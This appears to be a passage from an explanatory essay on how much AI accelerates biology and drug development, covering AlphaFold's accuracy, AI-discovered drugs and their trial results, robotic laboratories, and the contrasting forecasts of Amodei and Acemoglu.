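A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does. To determine the shape experimentally, researchers usually have to produce and purify the protein, then grow crystals for X-ray measurements or freeze samples for an electron microscope. This can take months or years. AlphaFold, a family of AI systems from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. By 2022, its makers had published more than 200 million predictions, while half a century of experiments had produced about 200,000 structures.

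For many proteins, a prediction now replaces the experiments that researchers would have done just to get a first picture of the fold. Predictions also save some work in the remaining experiments. X-ray data alone don't determine a structure, and crystallographers often had to prepare additional crystals to get the missing information. A good prediction can supply a starting model instead.

A drug developer needs to know more than a protein's fold, though. Jones points out that cells attach phosphate groups to proteins, which changes the proteins' activity, including their role in cancer. Researchers study such changes with mass spectrometry and other laboratory methods. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, already extends prediction beyond the fold to how proteins bind to other molecules, and it can account for some chemical modifications. But a predicted complex isn't evidence that the binding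 has the desired effect in a living cell.

Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with experimental measurements in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023). Even in the predictions with the highest confidence scores, errors were about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about a tenth of these predictions were badly wrong. The predictions are accurate enough to decide which part of a protein to study, but a chemist who wants to fit a molecule into a small pocket may need an experimental structure.

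A 2025 Innovation Growth Lab analysis, which Google DeepMind has publicised, counts against the idea that predictions have made experimental work redundant. It found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. The more productive laboratories may simply have adopted AlphaFold first. Even if AlphaFold caused the increase, this wouldn't prove that prediction and experiment are complements, because a more efficient method can lead people to do more of everything.

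AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive. Its predictions could replace new experiments because thousands of laboratories had already done so many and recorded the results in a common format. Many questions in biology, such as how a new compound affects the human liver over several years, have no such archive. More AI labour could improve the analysis of existing records, but somebody would still have to collect the missing ones.

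### Drug development

Rentosertib, a drug meant to treat the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the best-documented cases of AI in this field. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

| Stage | Time for rentosertib | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| From choosing a target to a drug candidate | About 18 months | AI proposed the target and the molecules, and chemists made and tested a selection |
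| From candidate to first human dose | About 9 months | Animal safety studies, manufacturing and permission to start |
| From first human dose to first patient in phase 2 | About a year and a half | Safety in healthy volunteers, then approval of the next trial |
| Phase 2a trial | More than a year, with 12 weeks of treatment per patient | Finding patients, treating them and following them up |
| Larger trials and regulatory review | Still ahead when the phase 2a results appeared | Number of patients, length of treatment and the regulators' decision |

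Insilico says that early discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, so its AI saved one to two and a half years. It also says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Agrawal and colleagues' account of search predicts this kind of saving. However, the comparison is the company's own, and nobody can know how long the same project would have taken without AI.

The later stages show no comparable saving. Treatment in the phase 2a trial takes 12 weeks per patient however quickly the drug was discovered, and most of the trial's length came from the need to find suitable patients at many hospitals. If a new drug ordinarily takes 12 years, three of them for discovery, and AI reduces discovery time to zero, the drug still takes nine years, so the whole process is only 1.33 times as fast.

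Xu and colleagues published the trial's results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). The 71 patients received a placebo or one of three doses. After 12 weeks, patients who took the highest daily dose all at once could exhale an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could exhale 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The trial mainly tested safety, and Xu and colleagues recommend larger and longer trials. Trials for this disease commonly treat patients for a year.

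A promising early result can also disappear. In May 2025, the company Recursion stopped developing REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain that it had found with the help of AI-based screening. The drug had seemed safe, and some early brain scans looked favourable, but longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit.

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. In phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug benefits patients, only about 40 per cent succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though the sample was tiny. One plausible explanation is that AI designs molecules that behave well in the body, but researchers still choose targets without knowing enough about the disease.

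The improvement in phase 1 would still matter. Suppose that half of all candidates pass phase 1, 30 per cent of the survivors pass phase 2, 60 per cent of those pass phase 3, and regulators approve 90 per cent of the rest. About 8 per cent of candidates then become approved drugs, so a company needs about 12 candidates per approved drug. If 85 per cent pass phase 1 and nothing else changes, it needs about seven. The company can develop 1.7 times as many drugs from the same number of candidates, but each successful drug spends as many years in trials as before.

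### Why the remaining tasks resist automation

In these cases, people do tasks for very different reasons. A task that only humans do limits research differently when AI lacks the skill to do it than when a person is required to sign off on it.

| What the task requires | Example | Kind of limit | What more AI labour can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical manipulation | Growing protein crystals | Ability | A great deal, if the laboratory has suitable robots |
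| Waiting for a natural process | Following lung disease for a year | Time | Choose better tests, or measurements that give an earlier answer |
| Approval and consent | A patient's agreement to join a trial | Permission | Prepare documents and evidence |
| Judgement about what is worth studying | Choosing a disease mechanism | Ability, and sometimes permission | Little, unless the AI's judgement is good enough |

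Engineers can automate physical manipulation more directly than any other research task. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 planned materials in 17 days. The robots mixed and heated powders, and AI software chose recipes and interpreted X-ray measurements of the products. Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues re-examined these measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many products were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified.

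The A-Lab's robots sped up the handling of materials, but the laboratory's useful output depended on whether somebody correctly identified what the robots had made. Better software could solve that identification problem, and a robotic laboratory can work at night and run many samples at once. But unlike scaling up inference compute, running a thousand times as many experiments requires many more laboratory machines, samples and chemicals. AI labour can design those machines long before a factory has built them.

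Waiting is harder to remove, because running a hundred cell cultures in parallel doesn't make any one of them grow faster. Sometimes researchers can replace a slow measurement with a quick one, such as the level of a substance in the blood that predicts whether a patient will live longer. AI could find many such markers, but to trust a new one, researchers need to compare it with what eventually happens to patients, and that takes at least one slow study. Records from earlier trials may already contain the data for this comparison for old kinds of drug, but less often for a new kind.

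Permission does not depend on how capable the AI is. A patient's consent to an experiment has to come from the patient or from someone entitled to act for them, so an AI system could not provide it by signing on their behalf. Regulators sometimes allow faster methods. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirement for antibody drugs and some others, partly in favour of computer models. In such cases, better AI can provide a reason to change the rules, but the agency decides whether to change them.

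The need for human judgement about what to study comes mainly from a limit on AI's ability, so it could disappear without any change in law or biology. Agrawal and colleagues' ten-year assumption is less secure than it was in 2025, because AI in mathematics has moved quickly from solving set problems towards possibly choosing them. In medicine, though, AI gets far less feedback on its choices, and a bad theory of a disease may look good until phase 2 trials. Funders and patients may also want to decide for themselves which diseases matter most, however good the AI's advice.

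The earlier ceiling on research capacity assumes that freed staff can speed up the human-only tasks. That may be true of tasks that need skilled hands or good judgement, but extra people can't shorten a year of follow-up. Counting that year as just another task overstates the possible speed-up.

### Amodei and Acemoglu

Dario Amodei accepts that such limits exist. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task gains from additional intelligence when other things are scarce. He argues that AI may run into bottlenecks at first but can gradually get around many of them, for example by designing new experiments or improving institutions. He therefore predicts that AI could compress 50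 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects much less. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. This figure excludes any revolutionary effect of AI on science. Agrawal and colleagues note that Acemoglu knew of AlphaFold and of AI's work on new crystals but thought large advances of this sort unlikely within ten years.

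Mathematics is the example that best supports Amodei's argument. Reading was a severe limit on long proofs, and Lean lets mathematicians avoid most of that reading. AlphaFold eased a similar limit for many protein folds, although it needed decades of experimental data first. Both cases make it hard to argue that AI won't change how scientists work within ten years.

The mathematical results are weaker evidence against Acemoglu's number. OpenAI claims that its models have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. But Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) cautions that this doesn't automatically yield faster algorithms for all the practical problems involved. Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills result will change how physicists work. Science can advance a great deal before the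 effects show up in productivity statistics.

Amodei's prediction is most specific about medicine, where clinical trials are the main difficulty for it. He replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs have small or unclear effects. A drug with a large effect can be tested on fewer patients. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. Doubling d from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore cuts the number of patients per group from 256 to 64.

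This is a good argument about trials that test for a benefit, but it works less well for rare harms. However well a drug works, doctors need to see about 3,000 patients without a single case of a side effect to be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. They also still need to find out whether a larger benefit lasts.

Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which regulators authorised after about nine months. They show that trials can be much faster than usual. But governments had paid for manufacturing in advance, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus was spreading so quickly that differences between the vaccine and placebo groups soon appeared. Trials for a disease that progresses over years would take longer, even with the same money and urgency.

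The prediction also depends on how often researchers need one discovery before they can make the next. If AI finds a hundred independent treatments at once, companies could test them side by side, provided they can recruit enough patients. A decade might then produce as many new drugs as a century would have otherwise. But suppose researchers need the result of one trial to design the next drug, and each round takes nine years. They could complete 11 rounds in a century but only one in a decade. Amodei's compression would require much shorter rounds, or models of the human body good enough to make most rounds unnecessary.

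No AI system has yet shown that it can do this for human trials. The best early sign would be a shorter time between a drug's first human dose and its approval, or a clear rise in the phase 2 success rate. Further cuts in molecule design time would be much weaker evidence, because AI has already shortened that step.
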